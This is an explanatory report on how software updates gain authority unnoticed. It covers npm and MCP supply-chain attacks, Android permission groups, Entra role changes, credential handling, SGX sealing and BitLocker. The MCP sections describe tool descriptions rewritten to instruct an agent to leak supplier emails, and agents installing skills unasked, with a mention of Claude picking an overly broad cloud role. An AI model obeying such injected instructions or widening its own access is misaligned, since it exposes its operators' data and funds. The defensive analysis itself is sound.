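The compromised release did serious damage in three hours. Axios gets over 100 million downloads a week, according to VentureBeat (2026), and the security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after publication. Huntress confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its own customers, so the total is probably much higher. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), 174,000 other npm packages depend on axios, and many of their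 users may never have heard of it. Infected machines were also hard to find afterwards because, Trend Micro reports, the malware deleted itself after running and put a clean decoy in its place.

The same developer controlled postmark-mcp throughout. This npm package let AI agents send mail through the email service Postmark, and Koi found that its first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every message to the developer's own server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025. OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, followed nine days later, on 26 September.

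Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. This is little more than a guess, since one organisation can download a package many times. Koi also says developers had come to rely on the tool every day, but ThaiCERT dates its first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. If ThaiCERT is right, the package had hardly any record of good behaviour by then.

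Many users probably trusted the name anyway. Postmark says that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm, so anyone who took the name as proof of origin was mistaken before the first update arrived. A check of the publisher would have correctly passed version 1.0.16, because it came from the same developer as the other fifteen versions. Impostors still use familiar names. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that someone published a malicious extension as Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace in November 2026.

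A publisher can also sell the update channel. The owner of QuickLens, a Chrome extension for searching with images, sold it through an online marketplace in early February 2026. On 17 February the buyer released a version that stole cryptocurrency data and affected about 7,000 users, according to CyberMaterial. Control of the extension included the right to update every installed copy, so the buyer did not need to break into anything. QuickLens is a less clear case than Cyberhaven because the new version also bypassed browser security settings and may have needed extra permissions to do so.

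A permission prompt would not have caught the malicious updates to Cyberhaven, axios and postmark-mcp, because none of them needed new permissions. Cyberhaven's extension could already read web pages, and postmark-mcp could already send mail. npm packages such as axios normally run with all the access of the user who installs them. All three updates would have satisfied even the freeze rule. Some attackers seem to plan for this. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* (2026) examined an extension that imitated Google's Authenticator app, asked for broad permissions it didn't need, and contained dormant components. DomainTools thinks the publisher was preparing for a malicious update that would need no further approval.

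### Provenance, second approvals and waiting

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a release. It would probably have helped against the axios attack. Datadog Security Labs found that the last genuine version had come through the project's automated build on GitHub, whereas the attackers published theirs with the maintainer's npm credentials. A company that accepted only releases from the automated build would have refused the malicious one.

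The TanStack attack of 11 May 2026 got past this check. The attackers ran their own code inside the project's release process and took over its signing identity. They published 84 malicious package files across 42 packages, all with valid provenance records that named the correct repository and workflow. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for such records, explains that the records were accurate but the build was compromised. Its Level 2, which npm's records meet, requires a hosted build system and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires that builds can't interfere with each other or reach the signing key. SLSA argues that a Level 3 system would have prevented the attack. SLSA has an interest in promoting its own standard, but the attackers did depend on the kinds of interference that Level 3 forbids.

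Even a perfect record does not reveal a developer's intentions. For postmark-mcp, it would have correctly named the developer who was copying the mail. Independent rebuilding offers more protection against a compromised build, because someone else compiles the same public source code on separate machines and can compare the results. In the Trivy attack, people were safe if they built the scanner from source or installed it through the official recipe of the package manager Homebrew, which also built it from source. This was because the attacker had never put the malicious code into Trivy's main source branch.

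Another defence is two-person release, in which nobody can publish alone. The Cyberhaven and axios attackers each needed to deceive only one person. TanStack had seven people with publishing rights, and according to devtake, stolen credentials from any one of them would have been enough. If a second maintainer had to approve each release from a different computer, an attacker would have to compromise both. As a related fix, Cyberhaven took permanent publishing rights away from its developers, gave its security team control of an emergency account, and arranged alerts for every new release. GitHub, which owns npm, has outlined staged publishing, with a review period before a package goes live.

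A project with only one developer, as postmark-mcp apparently was, has no second approver. Where there is one, they may still miss an attack on the release process, because they review clean source code and the build then adds something else. Attackers still target that process. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes malicious versions released through a project's own release workflows in November. An alarm for releases from failed runs can help. Both TanStack runs that published malicious packages ended with a failure status, and SLSA estimates that such an alarm would have caught them within minutes. TanStack didn't have one and heard about the attack from outsiders.

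Users can also wait before installing a new release. Some package managers have a setting that ignores any release younger than a chosen age, and it needs no cooperation from the publisher. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious axios versions, which npm removed within three hours. It would have been slightly too short for the malicious version of Cyberhaven's Chrome extension, which stayed active for just over 25 hours, although Chrome users normally get updates automatically and have no such setting. The firm would have needed to wait more than nine days to avoid the malicious postmark-mcp release. Waiting might not have helped projects that used Trivy's old tags, because those version numbers were not new.

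OpenAI attributed its axios incident in part to the lack of a waiting period and to a workflow that referred to a GitHub Action by a movable tag instead of a commit. It began introducing the waiting-period setting across the company, but the two computers affected by the TanStack attack in May didn't have it yet.

A firm that holds back every release for a week also leaves known security holes open for a week. It can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but then somebody has to judge which fixes are real. If everybody waits, somebody still has to find the malware. Security companies scan new packages automatically, so they would still catch much of it during the delay, but not malicious code that stays inactive until the waiting period is over.

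### Certificates that carry an agent's tool list

An AI agent can gain a new tool without any change to its own code, so Zhou proposes a capability-bound certificate that ties the agent's credentials to its tools. The certificate extends X.509, the certificate format that websites use to prove their identity.

The issuer makes a list of the agent's tools, recording for each one an identifier, a version, a hash and the permissions that go with it. It puts the list into a standard order and computes a single hash of the whole, H(cert). This goes into the certificate along with the name and version of the AI model, limits on what the agent may access, and an expiry date. When the agent asks to use a credential, a verifier carries out four checks:

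1. It follows the signatures on the certificate back to an issuer it trusts.
2. It computes the hash of the agent's present tool list, H(now), and requires H(now) = H(cert).
3. It checks that the credential is no more sensitive than the certificate allows.
4. It confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate.

If any check fails, the verifier refuses. For example, if an update gives the invoice agent a web browser, H(now) changes and the agent can't use the payment key until a person or organisation issues a new certificate. Ordinary use doesn't change the hash, because the hash doesn't include the agent's conversations or stored memories.

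Zhou reports that verification takes 97 microseconds. A more private version, in which the agent proves that its tools match without revealing all of them, takes 13.8 milliseconds. Both times are negligible compared with the time a language model takes to read an invoice. In trials with groups of 5 to 20 agents, the whole system added less than 0.02% to the running time and detected all seven attack scenarios without a false alarm. Zhou designed the scenarios, so the result shows that the mechanism works as intended, but not how well it would detect attacks by someone who had studied it.

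The greater burden is likely to be on human attention, because correcting a typing error in one tool's source code invalidates the certificate just as adding a new tool does, unless the grant also has a transition envelope, a list of the kinds of change after which it stays valid. The second check also relies on an accurate list of current tools. If the updated agent supplies that list, it can leave a tool out. The firm would do better to get the list from a gateway it controls, through which every tool call has to pass.

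The certificate states which model the agent should run but doesn't prove that the agent runs it. Zhou suggests repeating a sample of recorded requests on the named model and comparing the answers. If n independently chosen requests all pass, then with confidence 1 − α, a substitute model would fail the comparison on at most a fraction 1 − α^(1/n) of similar requests. For 100 requests and 99% confidence, the limit is 4.5%. At that limit, the model could still behave differently on one or two invoices in a night of thirty-one, and one may be enough for a fraudster.

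### An unchanged hash in front of a changed service

The certificate is weakest for tools whose code the issuer can't see. Zhou hashes the source code of open-source tools, but for closed-source tools hashes only a public description, which gives the name, the version, and the format of requests and answers. The invoice agent's payment connector runs on another company's server. That company can rewrite it completely without changing the description, and the hash will still match. For such a tool, the certificate amounts to name binding. Zhou says the certificate detects attacks that replace a tool while keeping its name and version, but that is true only where the hash covers the code.

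Ordinary websites have the same problem. Many load code from Optimizely, a service that shows visitors different versions of a page to find out which works better. *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in the service, which then delivered malicious code on at least 178 popular sites for about 16 hours. Checking the sites' own files would not have found the malicious code, because it came from Optimizely.

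Some publishers build their software this way on purpose. LayerX found a group of browser extensions that fetched new instructions from a server every five minutes, including which websites to target and what to insert into them, so their behaviour could change at any moment without an update through the store. The buyer of QuickLens used a similar method. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) looked through the extension's files and found only a function that creates images, because the harmful code arrived from a server while the extension was running.

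When outside code runs on the user's own machine, the user can sometimes pin it too. A web page can include a script's expected hash, and the browser will refuse to run the script if it doesn't match. This helps little with a service like Optimizely, whose customers want to change what it delivers without editing their pages. When the code stays on the provider's server, the customer has nothing to hash. Special hardware can certify which code a remote machine is running, but Zhou notes that most AI model services don't offer this.

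The firm could test the connector's answers instead, but only some changes show up in them. When an agent sent mail through postmark-mcp, the tool reported success and the message reached its recipient. The extra copy appeared only in the mail logs. For the payment connector, the equivalent record is the bank statement. The firm should get it directly from the bank and compare it with the payments the agent requested, since a connector that has started sending money elsewhere could still report success.

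## How updates gain authority without anyone deciding it

Under the ask-first rule, a new version gets more powers only after somebody approves them. Several widely used platforms seem to follow this rule but let powers grow in ways that the person who would have to approve them never sees. In most of the cases below, updates gained powers through features that somebody had designed for convenience, often years earlier, and not through a break-in.

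Updates add permissions often enough to matter. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (Taylor and Martinovic, 2016) compared snapshots of the store taken three months apart. Of the apps that had changed between two snapshots, an average of 13.2% had added at least one permission that guards private data, and 7.9% had removed at least one.

### Android's permission groups

Android automatically grants apps low-risk permissions, such as internet access. An app has to ask the user for permissions that expose private data, which Android calls dangerous. To limit prompts, Android sorts dangerous permissions into groups. If a user has granted one permission in a group and a later version of the app declares another from the same group, Android grants it without a prompt. An ordinary update can therefore allow an app that reads text messages to pick up login codes to send messages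 too, including to premium-rate numbers.

This design addressed a problem in earlier versions of Android. Before Android 6, released in October 2015, users had to accept an app's whole list of permissions at installation and approve any later additions. *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) explains that most developers therefore requested more permissions than they needed in the first version, so that later updates wouldn't trigger a prompt. The study also found that, across 2,865,553 releases, about 17% of apps had at some point gained a dangerous permission through permission groups, and that apps used over 56% of the permissions they gained.

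Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, repeated the measurement on 19.3 million app files from AndroZoo, a research archive of apps from Google Play and other stores. The files cover 5.97 million apps from 2013 to 2025, of which 2,244,575 had at least two versions. The researchers compared each version's declared permissions with those of the previous version, and counted an expansion whenever a new permission belonged to a group that the older version already used. They found at least one expansion in 381,026 of the apps with multiple versions (17%), and 928,452 added permissions in total.

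They also checked whether current phones still behave this way. For each of nine permission groups, they installed a small test app on Android 16, granted it one permission, and then installed an update that declared another permission from the same group. Android granted the second permission in all nine groups, with no dialog, notification or visible change in Settings. Settings has a single switch for photos and videos, so a user who allowed photos and later learns that the app can also read videos can't withdraw access to videos alone.

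The 17% probably overstates how many apps gained anything useful. The most common addition, with 177,685 cases, was permission to read the phone's shared storage, declared by apps that could already write to it. Android's write permission had traditionally included read access. In another 47,818 cases, apps with access to the user's precise location added approximate location. Together these make up 24% of all additions.

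The method has other limits. It examines only declared permissions, so it doesn't show whether a user ever granted the first permission in the group. The files go back to 2013, before Android 6 introduced the present system. For 22.77% of the expanding apps, the two versions came from different stores, so perhaps no phone ever updated from one to the other. But the effect also appears among apps collected only from Google Play, so mixing stores doesn't fully explain it.

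Silent expansion seems to have become rarer. The number of apps that expanded in a year peaked at about 22,000 in 2016 and was between about 500 and 2,700 in 2022–2024. Apps that still expand add more permissions, over 3.5 each in 2023–2024 compared with fewer than two before 2022. The yearly counts must leave many apps out, since even 22,000 apps in each of thirteen years would total 286,000, well short of 381,026. Because they are counts rather than shares, they may also partly reflect how many apps AndroZoo collected each year.

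Two changes in 2018 clearly caused some of the fall. Android 9 moved call logs out of the phone group and into their own, and Google Play restricted access to text messages and call logs. By 2020, expansions in those two groups had fallen 80% from their 2017 level. But Android 13 created a new way for permissions to expand when it introduced separate permissions for images, video and audio. An app that may see only images can silently gain the older, broader permission to read shared storage.

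Akanji and colleagues then asked whether malware uses this route more than other apps do. They counted an app as malware if at least 20 of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a scanning service, flagged any of its versions. Malware made up 1.63% of the expanding apps and 1.29% of all apps with several versions. The odds ratio was 1.35, where 1 would mean malware and other apps were equally likely to expand.

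Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared apps with similar numbers of permissions, and the ratio fell to 1.05. Apps that declare many permissions have more chances to expand. The 1.05 is an average across four groups. Among apps with 24 or more permissions, malware's odds of expanding were about twice those of other apps (2.06), but in the three groups with fewer permissions they were lower (0.70 to 0.93). Antivirus engines had also flagged 72.6% of the few apps that expanded within the text-message group as malware. Still, over 98% of all expanding apps were not malware, so better malware detection would leave nearly all of this silent expansion in place.

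The same study describes how an app can gain access that its developer may not have chosen. Android developers can define their own permissions to guard data their apps share. Unless they set a stricter level, any app that declares such a permission gets it automatically. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app used a permission of this kind to reach the other's data. They recreated the access for 39 pairs on Android 16, and all 39 test apps read the data, which included contacts, login credentials and, in one case, medical records. They located the code that made the request in 273 of the 307 pairs, and in 126 of those it was only in third-party libraries. A developer who updates a library could therefore unknowingly ship an app that reads another company's data.

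A phone's owner sees none of this, although Akanji and colleagues built a prototype that detects group expansions using only functions available to any app.

### When a role gains powers

Organisations usually give administrators permissions by assigning them a role, which is a named bundle of permissions. The platform's maker often decides what the bundle contains. If the maker adds a permission, everyone with the role receives it, even though the list of who holds which role hasn't changed.

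Microsoft's Entra ID, which manages accounts and access for organisations, has an AI Administrator role. According to Topedia Blog's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra*, its holders originally managed Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and could install an app for colleagues only if it needed no permissions. According to Microsoft's customer notice *MC1147969* (2025), they could still deploy agents only with consent from a Global Administrator, the most powerful role.

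On 6 March 2026, Microsoft announced in *MC1245636* (2026) that AI Administrators would be able to consent, for the whole organisation, to permissions requested by apps and agents. The one exception was permissions that let a program use Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's mail, files and other data, without acting for a signed-in user. Microsoft planned to finish the change by the end of March.

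The records of what happened next are incomplete. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) shows that in April a Microsoft writer left the role out of a documentation update to allow further discussion with engineers. *Ai Administrator* (2026) shows that in June the role's description gained two lines, on managing the policies for consent requests and on managing agent identities throughout their life. The permission to give consent seems to have come later. Asböck (2026) reports in *Permission update for the AI Administrator role in Entra ID* that, starting on 18 September, Microsoft added it, removed it and added it again. Before that, the role could only read such consents.

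The September date comes from Asböck's observation, but the March notice confirms that Microsoft intended the change. It is unclear whether AI Administrators could give consent some other way in the six months between. The new permission covers delegated permissions, which let a program act on behalf of signed-in users, either one person or everyone in the organisation.

Suppose the invoice firm made its office manager an AI Administrator in 2025 to look after Copilot. When version 2 of the invoice agent requests permission to send mail, the request waits for an administrator, as the ask-first rule requires. In September, Microsoft changed who can approve such requests, so the office manager can now approve this one on behalf of every employee, even though the firm still has the same rule.

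Microsoft justifies the change by arguing that routine work on agents should not need a Global Administrator. This is reasonable, because firms that had been giving people the most powerful role just to get agents approved can now stop. But the only opt-out the notice offers is to remove the expanded role from people who shouldn't have the new power, and they then lose the Copilot duties they were given the role for.

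An administrator who read the March notice would have known about the change in advance. One who relied on Entra's list of new features would have learned much less, because the June entry in *Whats New* (2026) reads only "Updated AI Administrator role." Alerts about role assignments don't help either. Topedia Blog reports that administrators received notifications when Microsoft assigned new roles for its data-governance product Purview, but redefining an existing role creates no new assignment to trigger an alert. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Roles to Manage AI* recommends reviewing AI role assignments every quarter. A reviewer would notice a redefinition only by checking what each role now contains as well as who holds it, and the review may come three months after the change.

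Platforms can also make their definitions stricter. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* describes a change, due for completion by July 2026, that required an administrator's consent for more kinds of access to mail and calendar data. Two months later, the change to the AI Administrator role let more people give that consent. The July change did not affect organisations with their own consent policy. Organisations that write their own policies and roles therefore avoid unwanted expansions, but they also miss improvements unless somebody copies them across.

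Upgrades to a whole operating system have had a similar effect. *Upgrading Your Android, Elevating My Malware* (Xing et al., 2014) described a type of flaw called Pileup. An app on an old version of Android could declare a permission that didn't exist yet, and the old system ignored it. When the user upgraded, the new system recognised the permission and granted it to the unchanged app without asking the user. The researchers found six flaws of this general kind in the part of Android that manages installed apps.

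### Tools that change after approval

An AI agent that uses MCP requests a list of tools from each tool server. The list gives every tool's name, description in ordinary language, and input format. The model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool, so a new description can work as a new instruction. The company behind the invoice firm's payment connector could add a line telling the agent to attach the supplier's recent emails to each payment request. No file on the firm's computers would change, so even Cursor's stricter check of its configuration file would not trigger a new approval prompt.

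The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that deals with tools, separates what programs must do from what they should do:

- A server may change its list of tools over time.
- If a server has declared that it announces changes to the list, it should notify the clients (the programs that connect agents to tools) that have subscribed to such notices.
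- Clients must treat a tool's annotations, which are labels such as "read-only", as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.
- Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and a person should always be able to refuse a tool call.

None of these rules requires a client to compare a tool's new definition with the approved one, or to ask for approval again if the two differ. The notices also cover only changes to the list, so a server that changes what a tool does but keeps its definition does not have to send one.

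The July version also made it easier to approve tools by name. Each request now carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise the call without reading the rest of the request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This is another case of name binding, because a gateway that permits "pay_invoice" will permit whatever the server now does under that name.

Annotations give little protection against a changed tool. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) pointed out in March that a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway, and that most clients trust a server once it is installed. If such a client skips confirmation for read-only tools, a server could avoid the prompts by relabelling a tool as read-only in an update.

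According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed, at least in early 2026. In *MCP*, a post on Cursor's support forum, a developer reports that both Cursor and Claude Code ignored change notices until the session restarted. Ignoring the notices delays a new tool, but the user still doesn't get to decide whether to accept it when it arrives.

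Asking for authorisation again after every change would be a lot of work. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed MCP servers through successive releases and found that, by the latest version, developers had modified or deprecated 54.6% of the initial tools (32.5% modified, 22.1% deprecated). Most of this was presumably ordinary maintenance. A client could skip asking about spelling corrections, but a small change of wording can also be an attack, so a person or program has to read the changed text.

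A public registry keeps no history of tool definitions to compare against, so an administrator who watched it closely could still miss a change in what a tool does. It keeps a history only of each server's description, package names and network addresses. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) used these three records to examine 37,160 version changes at 8,900 servers.

The best evidence that tools change while their version number stays the same comes from *ProbeID* (2026). The researchers recorded how tools on 16 servers answered a fixed set of requests, then repeated the requests over 77 days. In every repeat from day 22 onward, the same seven tools gave different answers, although each server still reported its original version. The researchers had already excluded three other tools whose answers changed because of the test set-up. Some services' answers vary normally, so *ProbeID* treats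 a different answer as a reason to check the tool again, not as proof that something is wrong.

Such checks can also limit the damage from a hostile change. In a simulated attack, a server that had passed the first check began returning false data. Refusing tools that failed a repeat check cut the share of corrupted results from 6.3% to 1.7%. The method suits tools that look up information. To test the payment connector this way, the firm would have to send real payments or persuade the connector's maker to provide a test account, and that account might behave differently from the live one.

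### Settings that return to the default

An update can also remove a protection that the user or administrator had added. When a new version renames or reorganises its settings, the installer must carry over the old choices. If it fails to recognise one, the program uses its default. For example, the invoice firm might have set version 1 to hold any payment to a new supplier for a day. Version 2 uses a different name for that setting, ignores the old one and pays at once. The payment service still enforces the €500 limit, but not the one-day delay, which was set only in the invoice program.

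In May 2018, while Facebook's engineers were building a new way for people to feature items on their profiles, a bug changed the suggested audience for new posts to "public" for 14 million users. The word "public" was visible on the screen where people wrote posts, but Facebook normally suggests the audience a person chose last time, so someone who had chosen "friends" months earlier had little reason to look. Facebook fixed the bug within days and told the affected users in June.

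Vendors sometimes change a default on purpose, as Anthropic did openly when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. For people who never chose a mode, an automated check may then handle requests they used to see. An installer that preserves every choice doesn't help them, because they relied on the old default without choosing it.

Debian, a version of Linux, deals with part of the problem. If an administrator has edited a settings file and a program's new version comes with a different one, the installer pauses and prompts for a choice between them, keeping the edited file by default. This preserves the administrator's choices, but the edited file may lack a protection added in the new version. The prompt also works only if someone is there to answer it or the installer is configured in advance to handle it. The invoice firm could instead copy the agent's settings before each update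 and compare them with the settings afterwards. This would reveal a changed or missing value, but not a setting whose value stays the same while its effect changes.

### Agents that install their own tools

An agent that can run commands can also add to its own abilities. For example, the *MCP Best Practices* page on ClawHub, a public catalogue of skills, gives a single command that installs the skill it describes. The command works the same way whether a person or an agent runs it. If an agent runs it, the skill's instructions become part of the running system, even though the vendor has released nothing and the agent's version number stays the same.

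Suppose the invoice agent receives a bill in Polish, then finds and installs a translation skill. The skill's instructions are to send the text to an outside service. If the agent may already run commands and use the network, it needs no further permission. In Zhang and Zhang's terms, the skill adds affordance rather than authority, but it lets the agent use authority it already had and wasn't using. A skill that included its own key to a service would add authority as well.

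ClawHub's page shows that an agent could do this, but not how often agents do it unasked. The nearest case with good evidence is from Anthropic, where Claude chose an overly broad cloud role, which is a permission rather than a tool. Surapani and colleagues note that agents increasingly find and combine tools while they work, so the opportunities are growing.

A tool server can also add tools at the agent's request. The developer on Cursor's forum wanted this because the definitions of all the tools on several servers take up space in the text the model has to read. A server could start with one tool for finding others and add the rest when needed. The developer's test server began with a single tool, and calling it added a second one to the server.

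The July version of the protocol seems to forbid that design, because a server's set of tools must not change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. However, a server can offer one general tool that accepts the name of an operation as input. Its maker can then add operations without changing the list of tools or any hash of it.

A firm can prevent much of this by letting the agent reach tools only through a gateway with a fixed list. But the gateway doesn't stop a skill made of instructions and scripts if the agent can run it with the command line it already has. The user's only chance to intervene may then be a prompt about an installation command, and users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all permission prompts.

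### Who could have noticed

The party best placed to notice a change is often not the one whose permission the program uses. The table sorts the changes by who could have found them using information they already had.

| Who could have noticed | Change | What they would have had to check |
|---|---|---|
| User | An agent installs a skill after showing a prompt | The command and the skill's contents |
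| User | An update resets a setting that appears on the screen | The setting, each time they use it |
| Administrator | A platform adds powers to an existing role | Notices from the platform and the role's current contents |
| Administrator | An update resets a setting in a configuration file | The settings before and after the update |
| Platform | An Android app gains a permission within a group | The permissions that the old and new versions declare |
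| Platform, here the agent's client | A server changes a tool's definition | The approved definition and the new one |
| Nobody at the firm, without special tests | A server changes what a tool does but keeps its definition | The tool's answers or an independent record of its effects |

The platform can detect changes most easily. Android has a list of the permissions each version declares, and an agent's client can store the definition that the user approved. A program can compare either with the updated version in well under a second, whereas an administrator has to read notices that mostly concern other things. The platform must still decide whether to show anyone the difference, and Google chose permission groups specifically to show people less.

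## What happens to credentials and secrets

Comparing two versions' permissions doesn't show who else has a copy of the payment key. A permission belongs to a particular program, and the system that enforces it can withdraw it, but a secret such as the payment key works for whoever holds it. If version 2 sends the key to a stranger, the stranger can make payments of up to €500 from any computer, and the payment service can't distinguish them from the agent's. Uninstalling version 2 or removing all its permissions doesn't prevent this, so the firm has to get the bank to stop accepting the key.

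The agent's login token for the mail system is probably a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. webdevkb's *Sender-Constrained Tokens (DPoP / mTLS) and Refresh Token Rotation* describes a safer kind that works only with a private key kept by the program, so a thief who intercepts the token can't use it. Version 2 can still use it, because it inherits the private key along with the token.

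### In a file, in a vault, or for an hour at a time

In the simplest set-up, the payment key and the login token are stored in a settings file next to the program. Version 2 runs under the same user account as version 1, so it can read both. Nobody approves this, and usually nothing records that a different program has read them.

The firm could instead keep the secrets in a vault, a separate service that gives them to programs that identify themselves. If the vault recognises the agent by its user account or its server, version 2 gets the secrets just as version 1 did. The firm gains a log of each request and a single place to replace a key, but the vault can't control what version 2 does with the key afterwards. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes advice on managing machine accounts, warns that an update can install correctly and still leave a program cut off from its secrets if a storage path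 has been renamed. It recommends testing whether the program can log in and retrieve its secrets after an update, not just checking the version number.

With short-lived tokens, the mail system and the bank grant access for a limited time, such as an hour. Version 2 can use version 1's tokens until they expire, and then it has to request new ones. It gets them if the issuer still recognises it as the same program, so expiry does far more to limit a thief with a stolen token than to restrict the updated program. Even an hour may be too long for payments. A thief making one €500 payment a second could take €1.8 million in that time if the account held enough.

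In a fourth arrangement, the agent never holds the payment key. It sends payment requests to a gateway run by the firm, and the gateway adds the key.

| Where the payment secret is | What version 2 gets | How long a stolen copy works |
|---|---|---|
| File | The key, usually with no record | Until the bank revokes it |
| Vault | The key, with an entry in the log | Until the bank revokes it |
| Short-lived token | The rest of the hour, then new tokens if the issuer recognises the program | Until it expires |
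| Gateway | No key, but it can still request payments | The agent has no copy to steal |

### Refresh tokens

A program can keep its access for months without a new approval, even if each access token is short-lived. Under OAuth, it often also receives a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that it exchanges for new access tokens. The server identifies the program by a client ID that the vendor registered, which normally stays the same between releases. Version 2 therefore keeps using the refresh token that version 1 stored, and the administrator who approved access to the mailbox sees no prompt. Most users would want this, since otherwise every app update would log them out.

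*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) gives the current security advice for the standard. According to webdevkb's summary, a program that keeps refresh tokens on a user's device must either tie them to a private key or rotate them. With rotation, the server issues a new refresh token at each use and cancels the previous one. If somebody later presents the cancelled token, this is a sign of possible theft, and the server may end the program's access.

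Refresh token rotation can cause trouble when a firm goes back to an older version of a program. Suppose version 2 runs overnight and exchanges its refresh token several times. In the morning, the administrator restores version 1 from a full backup, which includes the previous day's token. When version 1 uses that token, it looks to the mail system like a thief using an old copy. The administrator can avoid this problem by restoring the program without its stored tokens. Otherwise, the administrator has to approve access again.

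### Sealed storage, step by step

Sealed storage ties a secret to the software that may read it. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run partly inside an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of the computer can't read. Anati, Gueron and colleagues (2013), in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*, explain how an enclave can keep a secret on an ordinary disk. For the payment key, it would work like this:

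1. While the enclave loads, the processor logs its contents, their position in memory and their security settings. A hash of this log identifies the exact program. The processor also checks the vendor's signature and records a hash of the vendor's public key.
2. The enclave sends the bank a signed statement containing both hashes. If the bank accepts them, it sends the payment key over an encrypted connection.
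3. The enclave asks the processor for a sealing key, choosing whether to base it on the exact program or on the signer. The processor computes the key from that identity and from a value built into the chip.
4. The enclave encrypts the payment key with the sealing key and saves the result to disk. It doesn't save the sealing key, because the processor can compute it again.
5. After a restart, the enclave requests the sealing key again. If its identity is the same, it gets the same key and can read the payment key. A program with a different identity gets a different sealing key, which can't decrypt the file.

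If version 1 sealed the payment key to the exact program, version 2 can't read it and must request a key from the bank again, which gives the bank a chance to examine version 2. If version 1 sealed it to the signer, version 2 can read it immediately. Intel (2016) notes that the simpler sealing function in its developer kit uses the signer by default, so new versions can read existing secrets unless the developer chooses otherwise. Other applications from the same developer may be able to read them too.

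Sealing to the signer would be risky if old versions could read everything that new ones save. If the vendor released version 2 to close a security hole, an attacker could reinstall version 1 and use the hole to steal the new secrets. SGX prevents this by giving each enclave a security version number. An enclave can obtain sealing keys for its own number and lower ones, but not higher ones. If version 1 has number 1 and version 2 has number 2, version 1 can't read secrets sealed under number 2. This works only if the vendor raises the security version number, which is separate from the product's version number. Releases with the same security version number can read each other's secrets.

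Version 1 can also still read the copy it sealed under number 1. An attacker who reinstalls version 1 could use it to get the old payment key, even if version 2 has saved a better-protected copy. For credentials like this, Anati and colleagues suggest sealing to the exact program, so that the provider can revoke the old credential and issue a new one after somebody finds a vulnerability.

The same protection makes it harder to roll back an update. If version 2 seals the payment key only under number 2 and the firm then reinstalls version 1, version 1 can't open it. Version 2 could keep sealing the key under number 1 for its first few weeks, but any security flaw in version 1 would then still expose the key. Sealing also doesn't cover the whole agent, since an AI model on another company's server is outside the enclave.

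### When a firmware update locks the disk

Many office PCs use sealing every time they start. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, encrypts the disk with one key and encrypts that key with another, the volume master key. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in the computer, usually protects the master key. As the computer starts, it measures its firmware and other start-up software. The TPM releases the key only if the measurements match those recorded earlier, so a thief who alters the start-up software to get around Windows' login can't unlock the disk.

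A genuine firmware update changes the measurements too, and the TPM can't distinguish it from tampering, so it withholds the key. The computer then starts in recovery mode, where the user needs a 48-digit recovery password or a recovery key stored on a USB drive. Microsoft lists other possible triggers for recovery mode, including a new motherboard, a changed start-up order and a completely drained laptop battery. A user who has lost the recovery information may be unable to recover the data.

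Microsoft therefore tells users to suspend BitLocker before they install firmware from the computer's manufacturer. For firmware that arrives through Windows Update, Windows suspends BitLocker itself. The disk stays encrypted during a suspension, but BitLocker encrypts the master key with another key that it leaves unprotected on the same disk, so anyone who takes the disk can read it. According to Microsoft's *Suspend-BitLocker*, BitLocker also stops checking the integrity of the start-up software. When protection resumes, BitLocker seals the key to the new measurements, changes the master key and erases the unprotected key.

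By default, protection resumes after one restart. An administrator can raise this to up to fifteen restarts, or enter zero to leave protection off until someone turns it back on. Microsoft has acknowledged a problem involving Windows' first-time set-up in which protection doesn't resume automatically, so it is worth checking that protection is on after an update.

Suspending BitLocker briefly exposes the disk, but resealing the disk key afterwards carries a less well-known risk. When protection resumes, BitLocker accepts the measurements it finds without checking that the new firmware is what the owner meant to install. In effect, the owner has approved the change before seeing it. If an attacker changed the start-up software during the suspension, BitLocker could tie the disk key to the attacker's version.

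A looser binding causes fewer interruptions. BitLocker can rely on Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of start-up software, instead of on measurements of the exact firmware. A moderator on Microsoft's support forum says the exact measurements are more sensitive to firmware changes. SGX offers the same choice between binding to the signer and binding to the exact program.

In 2026 Microsoft was replacing Secure Boot certificates that would start to expire in June. It acknowledged in *April 14, 2026—KB5083769 (OS Builds 26200.8246 and 26100.8246)* (2026) that some PCs might ask for the BitLocker recovery key at the first restart after that month's update. This required five conditions, mainly that an administrator's policy included the Secure Boot measurement on a PC where Windows reported that BitLocker couldn't bind to it. The PC also had to be eligible for a start-up program signed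 with the new certificate and not yet be running it. Users had to enter the key only once, and Microsoft thought the combination of conditions unlikely on personal PCs.

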